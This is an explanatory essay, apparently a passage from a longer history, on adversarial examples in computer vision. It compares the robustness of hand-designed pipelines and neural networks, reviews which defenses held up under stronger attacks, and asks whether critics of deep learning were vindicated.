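People scored 0.96 on chairs when they saw the original photographs. Vondrick and colleagues took the gap as a measure of what HOG discards. That is probably right in part, but people did worse than the detector at finding people in the reconstructions, so HOG must have kept some information that the reconstructions lost.

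Fisher vectors were even harder to understand. Bach and colleagues wrote that people generally considered both Fisher vectors and deep networks to be "black box" predictors. They studied both on PASCAL VOC 2007 with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which divides a classifier's score among the features, then the patches, and finally the pixels, so that the shares add up to the original score. The resulting map shows which parts of the photograph supported the answer.

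The two systems seemed equally good at recognizing horses, with average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vectors and 81.60% for the network. But the maps showed that the Fisher-vector system relied on a copyright tag. For one photograph of a horse, almost all of the support for its answer came from the lower left corner, where the tag was. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues reported in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019) that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher-vector system's answer, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag from a horse picture hardly changed the network's answer.

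The tag problem was easy to understand once seen, but nobody had noticed it, although the dataset had been in use since 2007. The Fisher-vector system also relied on the texture of wool to recognize sheep and, as Torralba and Efros had feared, on water to recognize boats. A tag is visible, so adding one isn't an imperceptible attack, but it can make the system classify a car as a horse while changing only a very small part of the photograph.

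The comparison somewhat favors the network, which had learned from ImageNet before Bach and colleagues adapted it to PASCAL photographs, while the Fisher-vector system had only the PASCAL photographs. Some of the network's better behavior may have come from the extra data rather than its design. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the network had a shortcut too, recognizing some airplanes by the uniform blue padding that a program had added to make the pictures square. They missed this when they looked through the maps by hand and found it only with a program that sorts the maps into groups.

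### The missing comparison

To judge whether the skeptics' systems were safer, someone would have to attack both designs on the same photographs, allow the same size of change, and use versions with similar accuracy. Accuracy matters because Karpathy's linear classifiers and those of Szegedy and colleagues became harder to fool as they got worse. No published experiment seems to meet all of these conditions. The closest ones fall short in different ways:

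| Experiment | Same images | Equal limit on the change | Similar accuracy | Direct attack on designed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Yes | Mostly | Roughly | No, raw pixels |
| Tramèr and colleagues, SIFT against a text-reading network | Yes, 17 logos | No, L2 norm of 1.5 and 2.0 | Yes, 0 and 1 missed | Yes |
| Hsain and colleagues | Yes | Not stated for AlexNet | No | No, transfer only |

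The ad-blocker experiment comes surprisingly close to a fair comparison. SIFT and the text-reading network were about equally good at finding the same logos, and both failed every time under small changes. But 1.5 and 2.0 are the largest changes Tramèr and colleagues allowed, not the smallest that would have worked, so the figures don't show which system was easier to fool. Matching one known logo is also much simpler than choosing among 1,000 categories.

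The missing experiment would compare a hand-designed pipeline like Oxford's with a convolutional network weak enough to match the pipeline's top-5 error of about 27%. Researchers would attack both using gradients and using only the classifiers' output scores, then count the stronger attack on each photograph. They would also test random noise of the same size to distinguish the effect of deliberate attacks from ordinary sensitivity to noise.

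Unlike a bag of visual words, a Fisher vector divides each patch smoothly among all the Gaussians, so the gradient doesn't vanish. Dense SIFT also avoids keypoints that appear and disappear abruptly. A researcher could therefore take the gap between the top two scores for each photograph, divide it by the sum of slopes for that gap, and get a first estimate of how small a change would be enough to alter the classification. Nobody appears to have published that estimate for the systems that AlexNet beat in 2012.

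## Has designed structure made vision systems harder to fool?

If the skeptics are right that networks fail because nobody designed or understood their insides, adding components that people did design should make them harder to fool. Researchers have tried many such components, with mostly disappointing results. Training networks on attacks against themselves has worked much better. Designed components have usually either failed under a better attack, protected only against extremely small changes to the image, or added a point or two on top of that training.

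The usual measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a model still gets right when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to a fixed limit. The standard limit is 8 steps out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. Nobody can try every possible change, so a measured score is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower it.

### Fixed steps in front of the network

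Because tiny perturbations seem easy to remove, many early defenses processed the photograph before passing it to an ordinary network. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defenses that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them relied on gradient masking. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits the defenses' designers had set.

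One of the nine defenses used steps that an engineer could easily explain, such as cropping and rescaling the photograph, saving it as a JPEG, or rebuilding it from patches of clean images. In the designers' tests, the best versions kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0%. Because a cleaned-up photograph is almost the same as the original, they could ignore the cleaning step when calculating the gradient and still learn how to change the image to fool the system. Where a defense made random choices, they averaged the gradient over many of them.

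Another defense, thermometer encoding, was based on the theory that networks are easy to fool because they are too linear. It was meant to break the linearity by replacing each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The designers measured 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0%, because the encoding had only masked the gradient. Combining the encoding with adversarial training seemed to give 80%, but the network had learned to resist only the weak attack used in training. The true figure was 30% or less, well below what adversarial training achieved alone.

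Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explained the pattern by who moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can train on the attacks or design a step to remove them, and usually wins. If the defender has to move first, the attacker can study the defense and adapt, which is much harder to withstand. A defender who relies on a fixed filter has moved first and can't change the filter when the attacker adapts.

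### Training against an attacker

The main defense that has held up is adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average error J small. They looked for weights that make the *worst* error near each image small:

minimize over θ: the average over training images of [ the maximum of J(θ, x + r, y) over all r with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε ]

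The part in brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging perturbation r within the limit ε. The part outside is the defender's problem of choosing weights that perform well despite that perturbation. If the bracketed value is small enough for an image, no perturbation within the limit can make the network misclassify that image.

For each batch of CIFAR-10 photographs, the training program starts from a random change within the limit and takes seven small steps in the direction that raises the network's error, bringing any pixel that exceeds the limit back within it. It then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the altered photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a single step in 2014. With a limit as large as 8, Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained this way could handle the single-step changes it was trained on but had no resistance to an attack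 that took several steps.

The program never finds the true maximum, so the guarantee holds only in theory. The error has many separate peaks around each photograph, and the search could get stuck on a low one, much as skeptics once worried that training would get stuck in local minima. To see whether this mattered, Mądry and colleagues took a few images and restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each. The peaks they found were far apart but almost equally high, with no outliers. They concluded that other attacks using the gradient would probably not do much better, and so far that has been roughly right. Athalye and colleagues also tried to break this defense and could not show that it was weaker than claimed.

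The first results were modest. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 45.8% of images correctly under the strongest attack, while an undefended network gets almost none right. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, down from 95.2% with ordinary training.

Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks learned nothing useful and put every image in the same category, although the same networks could learn to classify unaltered images. A boundary that stays far from every training image has to bend more than one that only separates the categories. This result counts against the idea that simpler models would be safer.

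### Guarantees

Adversarial training trains a network to resist known attacks. Other methods prove that no change to a particular image, within a given limit, can fool the network. One way is to calculate an upper bound on how far any such change could move the network's scores. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an early bound for AlexNet, layer by layer, but it was far too loose to guarantee anything. Later methods calculate tighter bounds and train the network to improve them.

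*Randomized smoothing* gets a guarantee without looking inside the network. The program makes many copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, and takes a vote. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, give 1,000 copies as a typical number. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, where p is more than half. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

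R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies, so it is about 2.33 when p is 0.99. The proof works because a small shift of the photograph shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and most of the old cloud and the new one overlap. (A finite number of copies only gives an estimate of p, so in practice the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.)

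The guarantee covers only small perturbations. With σ at 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, and 99% of the votes, R is about 0.58. The perturbations that fooled AlexNet had an L2 norm of roughly 2.5. Covering them with the same share of the votes would take noise with a standard deviation of about 1.07, more than the full range from black to white, and few networks could still recognize much through it.

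Smoothing should still interest the skeptics, because it provides a theorem about a network's behavior that holds even if no one understands how the network works.

### Copying the visual system

Most of these perturbations don't fool people, so some researchers have built in what biologists know about vision. The crude program that Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo tested in 2008 was a fixed imitation of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues, including Cox and DiCarlo, put a more faithful imitation at the front of ResNet-50, a standard image network. They replaced its first learned layers with fixed filters, whose sizes and orientations they drew from measurements of real neurons. They also added random noise, because a neuron's response to the same picture varies from moment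 to moment. The rest of the network learned from ImageNet in the usual way.

The last row of this table comes from the differences they reported when they removed the noise:

| ResNet-50 version | Unaltered photographs | Under attack | Blur, snow and other ordinary damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| V1 front end | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
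| V1 front end without noise | 74.3% | 20.5% | 41.5% |

The front end nearly matched adversarial training under attack and kept nine more points of accuracy on ordinary images. This looks like the best evidence for designed structure, but the test used extremely weak attacks. The limits on how much each pixel could change ranged from one brightness step down to a quarter of a step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. The adversarially trained network had been trained against changes of four steps, so it gave up ordinary accuracy to resist larger changes than the test included.

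The noise also accounted for much of the improvement. Without it, the front end raised robust accuracy by only about four points. But adding noise alone to a standard ResNet-50 gave less than half of the total improvement in a combined score for attacks and ordinary damage, so the full improvement seems to have required both the noise and the designed filters.

Noise is a reason for suspicion because it can hide the gradient. To guard against this, Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradient samples at every step and confirmed that larger changes and longer attacks always did more harm. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a noisy defense can pass such checks even when its score comes from hiding the gradient. The network kept more than half of its gain when Dapello and colleagues switched the noise off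 during the attack, which is better evidence that some of the improvement was probably real, at least for very small changes. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) builds on the same front end but leaves out the noise, so it doesn't settle the matter.

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) of Google DeepMind proposed a bolder design, inspired by the tiny, constant movements of the eye. They gave a network several copies of each image at once, at different resolutions and with random shifts and noise. They also combined the predictions of its intermediate layers so that no single layer dominated. They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, roughly level with the best models of the time. When they altered images to fool the network, the changes often looked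 to people like the new category, which suggested that the network was using sensible features.

Zhang and colleagues retrained the defense from its public code. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62% under standard attacks and 11% under attacks designed for it. The random steps and the method of combining layers had made the error surface so jagged that following the gradient did not help an attacker. (Fort found that a bug in their first version allowed changes ten times too large, so attacks need checking too.) Changes that people can interpret turned out to be poor evidence of robustness. This matters for the skeptics' preference for systems they could understand, because a network can appear to rely on the right features and still be easy to fool.

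Most published scores come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and defenses with an added front end can score well on it without being robust. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks that scored close to the record on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but lost almost all their accuracy when the attack accounted for the front end.

### Teaching a network about parts

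Another old idea in vision is that people recognize an object by its parts, so a bicycle is something with two wheels, a frame and handlebars. Changing a few pixels shouldn't stop a system from recognizing a wheel. Researchers had reported encouraging gains with earlier part-based networks, but only on small sets of categories that suited the method.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, tried it on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Fifty people spent about 8,000 hours outlining the parts of objects in 100,000 photographs, and a program used their work to label the parts in the rest. Li and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks adversarially, with and without this information:

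| Use of parts | Unaltered | Limit of 4 steps | Limit of 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| Hand-labeled photographs only | 65.5% | 33.0% | 9.4% |
| Part labels applied only to the last layers | 67.3% | 36.9% | 8.8% |
| Network finds parts, then names the object from them | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% |
| Part labels applied at three levels of detail | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |

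The best version gained a point in robust accuracy and slightly more than half a point on unaltered photographs. It gained more against attacks with other kinds of limit, so the average gain over four tests was 1.5 points. Robustness rarely improves without some loss of ordinary accuracy. But the gain is small for 8,000 hours of work, and two of the versions did worse than using no parts at all.

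The winning design also differs from what a skeptic would have had in mind, because it learns to identify parts only as an extra task during training, then discards the layers that do so. The more understandable design, which finds the parts and uses them to classify the object, was slightly less robust and needed more than twice as many parameters. Li and colleagues say that ROCK, an earlier model that classified objects from their parts by a fixed procedure, may have looked more robust than it was because that procedure blocks the gradient.

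### How robust are the best models now?

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for Mądry's network to 71% six years later. Larger networks and more data account for much of the rise, though extra computing power helps less than it does in ordinary training.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, pushed this approach about as far as anyone has. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so they used image generators to make hundreds of millions more images. Their largest network reached 73.71%. They also found that earlier teams had balanced network size and training data poorly. One of their networks was less than a third the size of the previous record holder and did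 about a percentage point better with the same amount of computing.

The top model in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 review of the main public ranking, scores 75.28%. It has the same architecture as Bartoldson's network, plus a designed step that suppresses small variations in each feature. That step contributes to the record, but it adds about 1.5 percentage points to a network that already scored nearly 74%. The newest CIFAR-10 models in the ranking date from 2024, which suggests that progress on this test has slowed or that people have lost interest in it.

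Bunzel's main concern is the cost. The last column compares each model with the same kind of network after ordinary training, or with a close relative where no figure existed:

| Test | Models | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
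| ImageNet, 4 steps | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image and all mistakes are equally bad, the robust model is the better choice only when more than about 7% of the images are attacked. Most programs that sort photographs will never face attacks that often.

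A perfect score on this test may not be possible, or even desirable. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much data and computing power people used. Reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. They also looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network. Three members of the team tried to label these images and got only about 64% right. In many cases the attack had changed what the picture showed, so that a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. They judged 727 of the images invalid. Without those, the network's score rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people is about 96%. That gap is large, but smaller than the usual figures suggest. The evidence for this is thin, though, because it comes from three researchers grading images from their own experiment.

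Tests suggest that models that handle both images and language can also be fooled. GPT-4 got 44% of the same 2,629 images right, 20 points less than the people did, although the attack had targeted a different network. The attack may not have caused all of those mistakes, since CIFAR-10 images are tiny and blurry, and Bartoldson and colleagues didn't report how GPT-4 did on the unaltered versions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also misled large image-and-language models with images altered to fool other models, but many of the changes were visible. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both tests, so these results are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

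### Learned structure

Nearly all the robust accuracy in these comparisons comes from training against an attacker. Most of these networks also share a convolutional layout that people designed, and none of the experiments shows how robust a network would be without it. But the well-understood components that researchers added to that layout have contributed little lasting robustness.

Adversarial training seems to produce some of the structure that designers were trying to build in. Dapello and colleagues compared 30 networks with recordings from neurons in area V1 of macaques. The three adversarially trained networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the other 27, and about as well as the front end that the team had built to imitate V1. Li and colleagues measured how often a network makes the same mistakes as people, beyond what chance would produce. Teaching a standard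 network about parts raised this score from 0.195 to 0.204, while adversarial training raised it to 0.252 without using any information about parts.

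## Did the results vindicate the skeptics?

The people who presented adversarial examples as proof of something wrong with neural networks were mostly journalists, bloggers and, later, a cognitive scientist. No vision researcher on record as a skeptic before the 2012 contest seems to have claimed in print that the results proved the skeptics right. The case for vindication therefore rests on other people's arguments, most of which appeared after May 2014.

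### The coverage of 2014

Szegedy and colleagues had called their paper *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and most readers took it to be only about networks, although it also reported fooling linear classifiers. In *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net* (2014), Slashdot asked what would happen if a self-driving car's network mistook a pedestrian for clear road. In June, Ran Bi, a master's student at New York University, wrote *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* (2014) for the data science website KDnuggets. Bi reported that researchers had found the flaw in "almost every deep neural network" but didn't mention the linear classifiers.

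In 2014, Adrian Rosebrock, who runs the computer vision blog PyImageSearch, described "a gaping hole lurking in every deep neural net". He supported research on deep learning but was sick of the hype, and he admitted to a bias toward random forests, the method in his dissertation. He concluded that learning from raw pixels still had a long way to go, which is close to what a skeptic might have said.

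When readers asked about alternatives in the comments, Rosebrock conceded that the weakness wasn't limited to deep networks. He said an attacker could fool an SVM in the same way, by adjusting the image to raise the SVM's error. When another reader suggested giving the network something more abstract than pixels, he answered that even with SIFT and HOG there would always be ways to "confuse" a model.

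Rosebrock also worried that if invisible changes could ruin a network's accuracy, messy real-world pictures would too. The paper's figures don't support this, since random noise of the same size hardly affected the networks.

The meaningless images of Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune brought a second round of coverage. Slate's *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can’t Tell What’s in These Simple Pictures* (2015), reprinted from Wired, connected them to the opacity of neural networks: "Even when it works, we don't always know how it works." When Clune discussed the images at the NIPS conference in December 2014, he noticed that newer researchers were surprised, while older ones found the results perfectly understandable, although they might have predicted a different outcome.

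This comes closest to showing that experience had prepared people for such failures, but it's weak evidence. Clune was describing people at a machine learning conference, many of whom worked on neural networks. They were also reacting to images of static and abstract patterns, not to altered photographs. If they would have predicted a different outcome, they hadn't foreseen this one.

### Lipton and Goodfellow reply

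Zachary Lipton, a doctoral student working on deep learning, answered Bi's headline in a KDnuggets article titled *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*. He thought the papers were good but the press had sensationalized them. In his view, the results were shocking only to people who expected networks to think like humans, and nearly all machine learning had the same problem.

Lipton gave simple examples. A logistic regression classifier might use thousands of features, and an attacker could push just one of them very high or very low. Someone who could look at only a few features at a time might miss the change. In a decision tree, switching a single yes-or-no feature can send an example down the wrong branch. As for meaningless images, any linear classifier will be confident about some point that is far from both its boundary and every example it has seen. Lipton stressed that this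 applies even to simple, well-understood models that "come with theoretical guarantees".

Lipton's argument is broadly right but doesn't fully cover photographs. He acknowledged that pixel values have limits, so an attacker can't change one pixel arbitrarily far. Attacks on images instead rely on thousands of tiny changes that add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues had explained. Lipton offered no experiment, but Karpathy soon supplied one in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*.

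Lipton was less convincing when he played down the practical risk. He wrote that an attacker needs access to the model, while a spammer, for example, can see which messages get through Google's filter but can't examine the filter itself. Lowd and Meek had shown in 2005 that seeing which messages get through can be enough to evade a filter.

Ian Goodfellow joined the discussion in the comments and then turned his remarks into a 2015 article for KDnuggets, where he listed the idea that deep learning is especially vulnerable as a myth. His team had fooled every model it had tested, including nearest neighbor, and the most resistant was a deep network with adversarial training. He also corrected Lipton's point about access, since an attacker can train a separate model and use it to make images that fool the target.

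Goodfellow had a stake in the answer, and his evidence that deep networks can resist adversarial examples was weaker than it sounded. The published tests had used a one-step attack, and Mądry and colleagues later showed that passing such a test proves little. The general claim has held up better, because stronger adversarial training did produce more resistant networks.

He also pointed out, as the coverage had not, that until recently nearly any input could fool an object recognition program, and researchers were surprised when one worked. Oxford's 2012 entry, for example, failed on 27% of ordinary photographs even with five guesses for each. An invisible change that made such a program fail would not have made headlines.

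Goodfellow and colleagues had also defended deep networks in 2014, arguing that, unlike linear models, they can at least represent a function that resists attack. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a large enough network can represent such a function, but not that training will find it.

This is a fair defense of networks against linear models of pixels, but the skeptics didn't use those. Oxford's system applied a linear SVM to Fisher vectors, which aren't a linear function of the pixels. The theorem doesn't settle whether such a system could resist attack, but it does point to one disadvantage. If no weighting of the chosen features resists attack, training the SVM further can't help, whereas a network can learn different features.

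### Later critics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, was the best-known critic to use adversarial examples against deep learning. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) listed ten concerns, including that people often can't fully trust a network's answers. Marcus credited Szegedy and colleagues with perhaps the first report of "spoofability" and wrote that four years of research had produced no robust solution.

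Marcus's examples vary in kind. One is a deliberate attack, a 3-D printed turtle that a network took for a rifle. Another is an ordinary mistake by a British police program, which confused sand dunes with nudes. In a footnote, he adds a network from the 1980s that gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail". If all of these are the same failure, then almost any silly error by a network would have confirmed the warning.

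Marcus can point to a specific earlier prediction. In 1997 he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers in training. The networks then copied other even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, turning 15 into 14, for example. Marcus concluded that networks do well near their training examples and fail farther away, and he now describes their vulnerability to being fooled as an extension of that problem.

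On the most natural reading, his rule wrongly predicts that a network that can handle new photographs will also handle adversarial examples. A photograph whose pixels have changed by less than two brightness steps on average is far closer to the original than any other photograph is.

A more generous reading links Marcus's experiments to adversarial examples through gaps in the training data. His networks were trained on even numbers, which always end in zero in binary, so the last digit never varied in their training data. Tanay and Griffin describe a similar gap in image classifiers, which can attach a large weight to a feature that hardly varies in real photographs. But Marcus's networks ignored the unfamiliar change, while image networks overreact to it. A theory that fits both outcomes predicts that networks will mishandle unfamiliar changes, but not that they will overreact to them.

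Marcus also offers little support for the skeptics' own methods. He calls deep learning a valuable tool for recognizing images when there is plenty of data, and he writes that "all statistical techniques suffer from deviation from their assumptions", which would include SVMs.

Other critics could have cited adversarial examples but apparently didn't. Vladimir Vapnik, who co-invented the SVM, criticized deep learning at a conference in Berlin in October 2015. According to Lipton's KDnuggets report, *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015), Vapnik said that deep learning had the flavor of brute force, which he called the devil's way of working, and that it distracted researchers from understanding how learning happens. The report covers only highlights, but adversarial examples aren't among them.

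In Communications of the ACM in 2017, the former skeptic Malik reviewed the doubts that he and his colleagues had in 2012, and he didn't mention adversarial examples either. In an undated page called *Deep Learning*, a vision researcher at McGill University asks why the field has "abandoned good old fashioned science". The researcher describes a lecture slide with a picture on one side, the word "cat" on the other and a box in between, and adds, "That box is black." This is the old complaint about opacity, and the researcher doesn't use adversarial examples to support it.

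One explanation is that by 2014 many former skeptics were using networks themselves. They may also have known how their own systems behaved.

### A critic from inside computer vision

Alan Yuille, of Johns Hopkins University, helped run a workshop on the future of computer vision at MIT in August 2011, where participants disagreed enormously about deep networks. LeCun predicted that everyone would soon use them. Yuille and Liu (2018) don't say in *Deep Nets* which side Yuille took, but in a shorter version published in The Gradient, *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, they say LeCun was right.

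They count adversarial examples among the limitations of deep networks and attribute them partly to the finite size of datasets. Infinitely many images lie arbitrarily close to the training photographs, so a network will probably get some of them wrong. This explanation must be incomplete, because it applies equally to random changes, which rarely cause errors. They also concede, as the coverage of 2014 had not, that people can attack any vision algorithm and that most others would be "much easier" to attack than deep networks. They cite no experiment for this, so it is the judgment of experienced researchers, not a measurement.

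Yuille and Liu are more worried about changes that anyone can see. When researchers pasted a guitar into a picture of a monkey in the jungle, a network labeled the monkey a person and the guitar a bird, presumably because people hold guitars and birds live in jungles. Another network's score for detecting a sofa ranged from 0.1 to a perfect 1.0 depending on the camera angle.

More data may not solve this. Yuille and Liu imagine a graphics program that draws a single object using 13 settings, such as lighting and camera position. With 1,000 values for each setting, it could draw 1,000¹³ = 10³⁹ different pictures, far too many for any dataset to cover. They regard sensitivity to context and to adversarial attacks as early warnings of this larger problem, but they don't think either one necessarily rules out deep networks.

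Yuille and Liu's alternative, the *compositional model*, is close to what the skeptics wanted. It represents an object explicitly as parts put together according to rules. They argue that such a model is easier for people to diagnose and "hence harder to fool". Their best evidence is that a compositional model did much better than deep networks at reading CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. But CAPTCHAs test clutter and overlap, so this result doesn't show that the model can withstand invisible changes to an image.

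Adding part labels to a network raised its robust accuracy by only about one percentage point in Li and colleagues' work, though the network wasn't a compositional model in Yuille and Liu's sense. Yuille also knew firsthand how hard it is to judge robustness. He co-wrote a defense that made small random changes to each image, and Athalye and colleagues broke it, as the 2018 article acknowledges.

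### What would vindication require?

For adversarial examples to vindicate the skeptics, three statements would have to be true:

1. The skeptics warned of this failure.
2. The reason they gave is the reason it happens.
3. The failure is special to neural networks, or at least much worse in them.

The third claim depends on the evidence about hand-designed systems, which is incomplete but gives little sign that they are immune to adversarial examples. Rosebrock, Lipton, Goodfellow, and Yuille and Liu all rejected this claim. The first two claims depend on what the critics meant by each complaint.

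A criticism of neural networks should count as a prediction of adversarial examples only if it dates from before their discovery and applies to networks that do well on new photographs. It must also be a claim that would have been wrong if tiny changes to an image had turned out to be harmless.

The second statement needs a different test. If the defect critics complained about is the real cause of the failure, classifiers without that defect should be harder to fool, and changes that prevent the failure should usually also remove the defect.

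The concern about local minima fails both tests. It gave no reason to expect trouble from a network that had trained well. Logistic regression is also easy to fool, although it has no local minima worse than the global minimum, and adversarial training makes networks more robust without making their training problem convex.

The skeptics' concern about overfitting holds up better as an explanation of adversarial examples than as a prediction of them. The skeptics expected poor scores on new photographs, but the networks scored well. In November 2014 Shalizi observed in his *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* that the networks weren't "over-fitting in any obvious sense". Goodfellow reported that his team had tried the usual remedies for overfitting, such as penalties on large weights, training with noise and averaging several models, without success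 against adversarial examples. Still, Tanay and Griffin's results suggest that a less obvious form of overfitting may be part of the cause, though those of Ilyas and colleagues suggest that it can't be the whole cause.

The lack of theory looks like a more serious complaint. Serrà (2019), in *When the State of the Art Is Ahead*, wrote that the success of deep learning seemed unrelated to any formal understanding of it. But the theory the skeptics admired wouldn't have predicted adversarial examples. It gives conditions under which a classifier's error on new photographs will be close to its error on the training set, but it doesn't cover the worst change an attacker could make. Martin Azizyan pointed out at Shalizi's reading group that even a classifier with mistakes arbitrarily close to every image could have a low ordinary error. Shalizi suggested that the networks were doing exactly what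 they had been designed to do. Their training, like an SVM's, rewarded correct answers on typical images but not small-scale continuity.

The complaint about invariance came closest in form to a prediction, because the question about moving images at the Florence workshop had a definite answer that could have counted against either side. It also identified a real weakness, as the sofa results show, and Marcus quotes Hinton worrying about how convolutional networks cope with new viewpoints. But a classifier can give the same answer wherever the object is and still change its answer when an attacker adjusts a few thousand pixels. SIFT compensates for rotation by design, and attackers exploited that step.

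### Can anyone say where a black box will fail?

The complaint that neural networks are opaque is the hardest to dismiss, although in its simplest form it would be true whether or not tiny changes to an input fooled them. Marcus himself wrote that opacity might not matter in a system that was robust enough.

A better version of the argument is that people must understand a system to work out in advance which inputs will cause trouble, so that they can test or avoid them. Otherwise they discover the failures by surprise, as the researchers who found adversarial examples did. On this view, the skeptics didn't have to name the failure, as long as they said that nobody could rule it out.

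This argument fits some parts of computer vision. Yuille and Liu cite stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing two pictures taken from slightly different positions. Researchers know that shiny surfaces and areas without texture cause it to fail, so they can vary those hazards with computer graphics and test which programs still work. Yuille and Liu add that nobody can draw up such a short list of hazards for most visual tasks.

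The trouble with the argument is that "it may fail where you don't expect" is good advice about any classifier. To count specifically against networks, opacity would have to raise the chance of this failure. In other words, the ratio

P(tiny changes fool it | people can't follow it) / P(tiny changes fool it | people can follow it)

would have to be well above 1. Nobody has measured this ratio across a fair sample of classifiers. But a linear classifier is about as easy to follow as a classifier can be, since its whole method is one weighted sum, and tiny changes fool many of those too. The hand-designed systems were also less transparent in practice than in principle. Researchers could explain every step of HOG and still not know why a detector saw a car in a patch of sea.

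Robustness and transparency are somewhat connected. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training made a network's weights noticeably easier to interpret. But they made the network robust by training it against attacks, not by understanding it, and the more readable weights were a side effect.

Understanding a classifier also doesn't reveal its weaknesses unless someone looks for them. The skeptics could have found the weakness in a linear SVM on pixels by dividing its score by the total size of its weights, which shows how small a change can flip the answer. Spam researchers were asking similar questions about email by 2004, but there is no sign that any of the skeptics asked them about pixels.

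That calculation shows one advantage of a system that people can follow, because it establishes how vulnerable the linear SVM is. For a network, a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak, as the designers of several broken defenses discovered. Opacity has made it much harder to find out how vulnerable any particular network is, although it gave no indication beforehand that networks would have adversarial examples.
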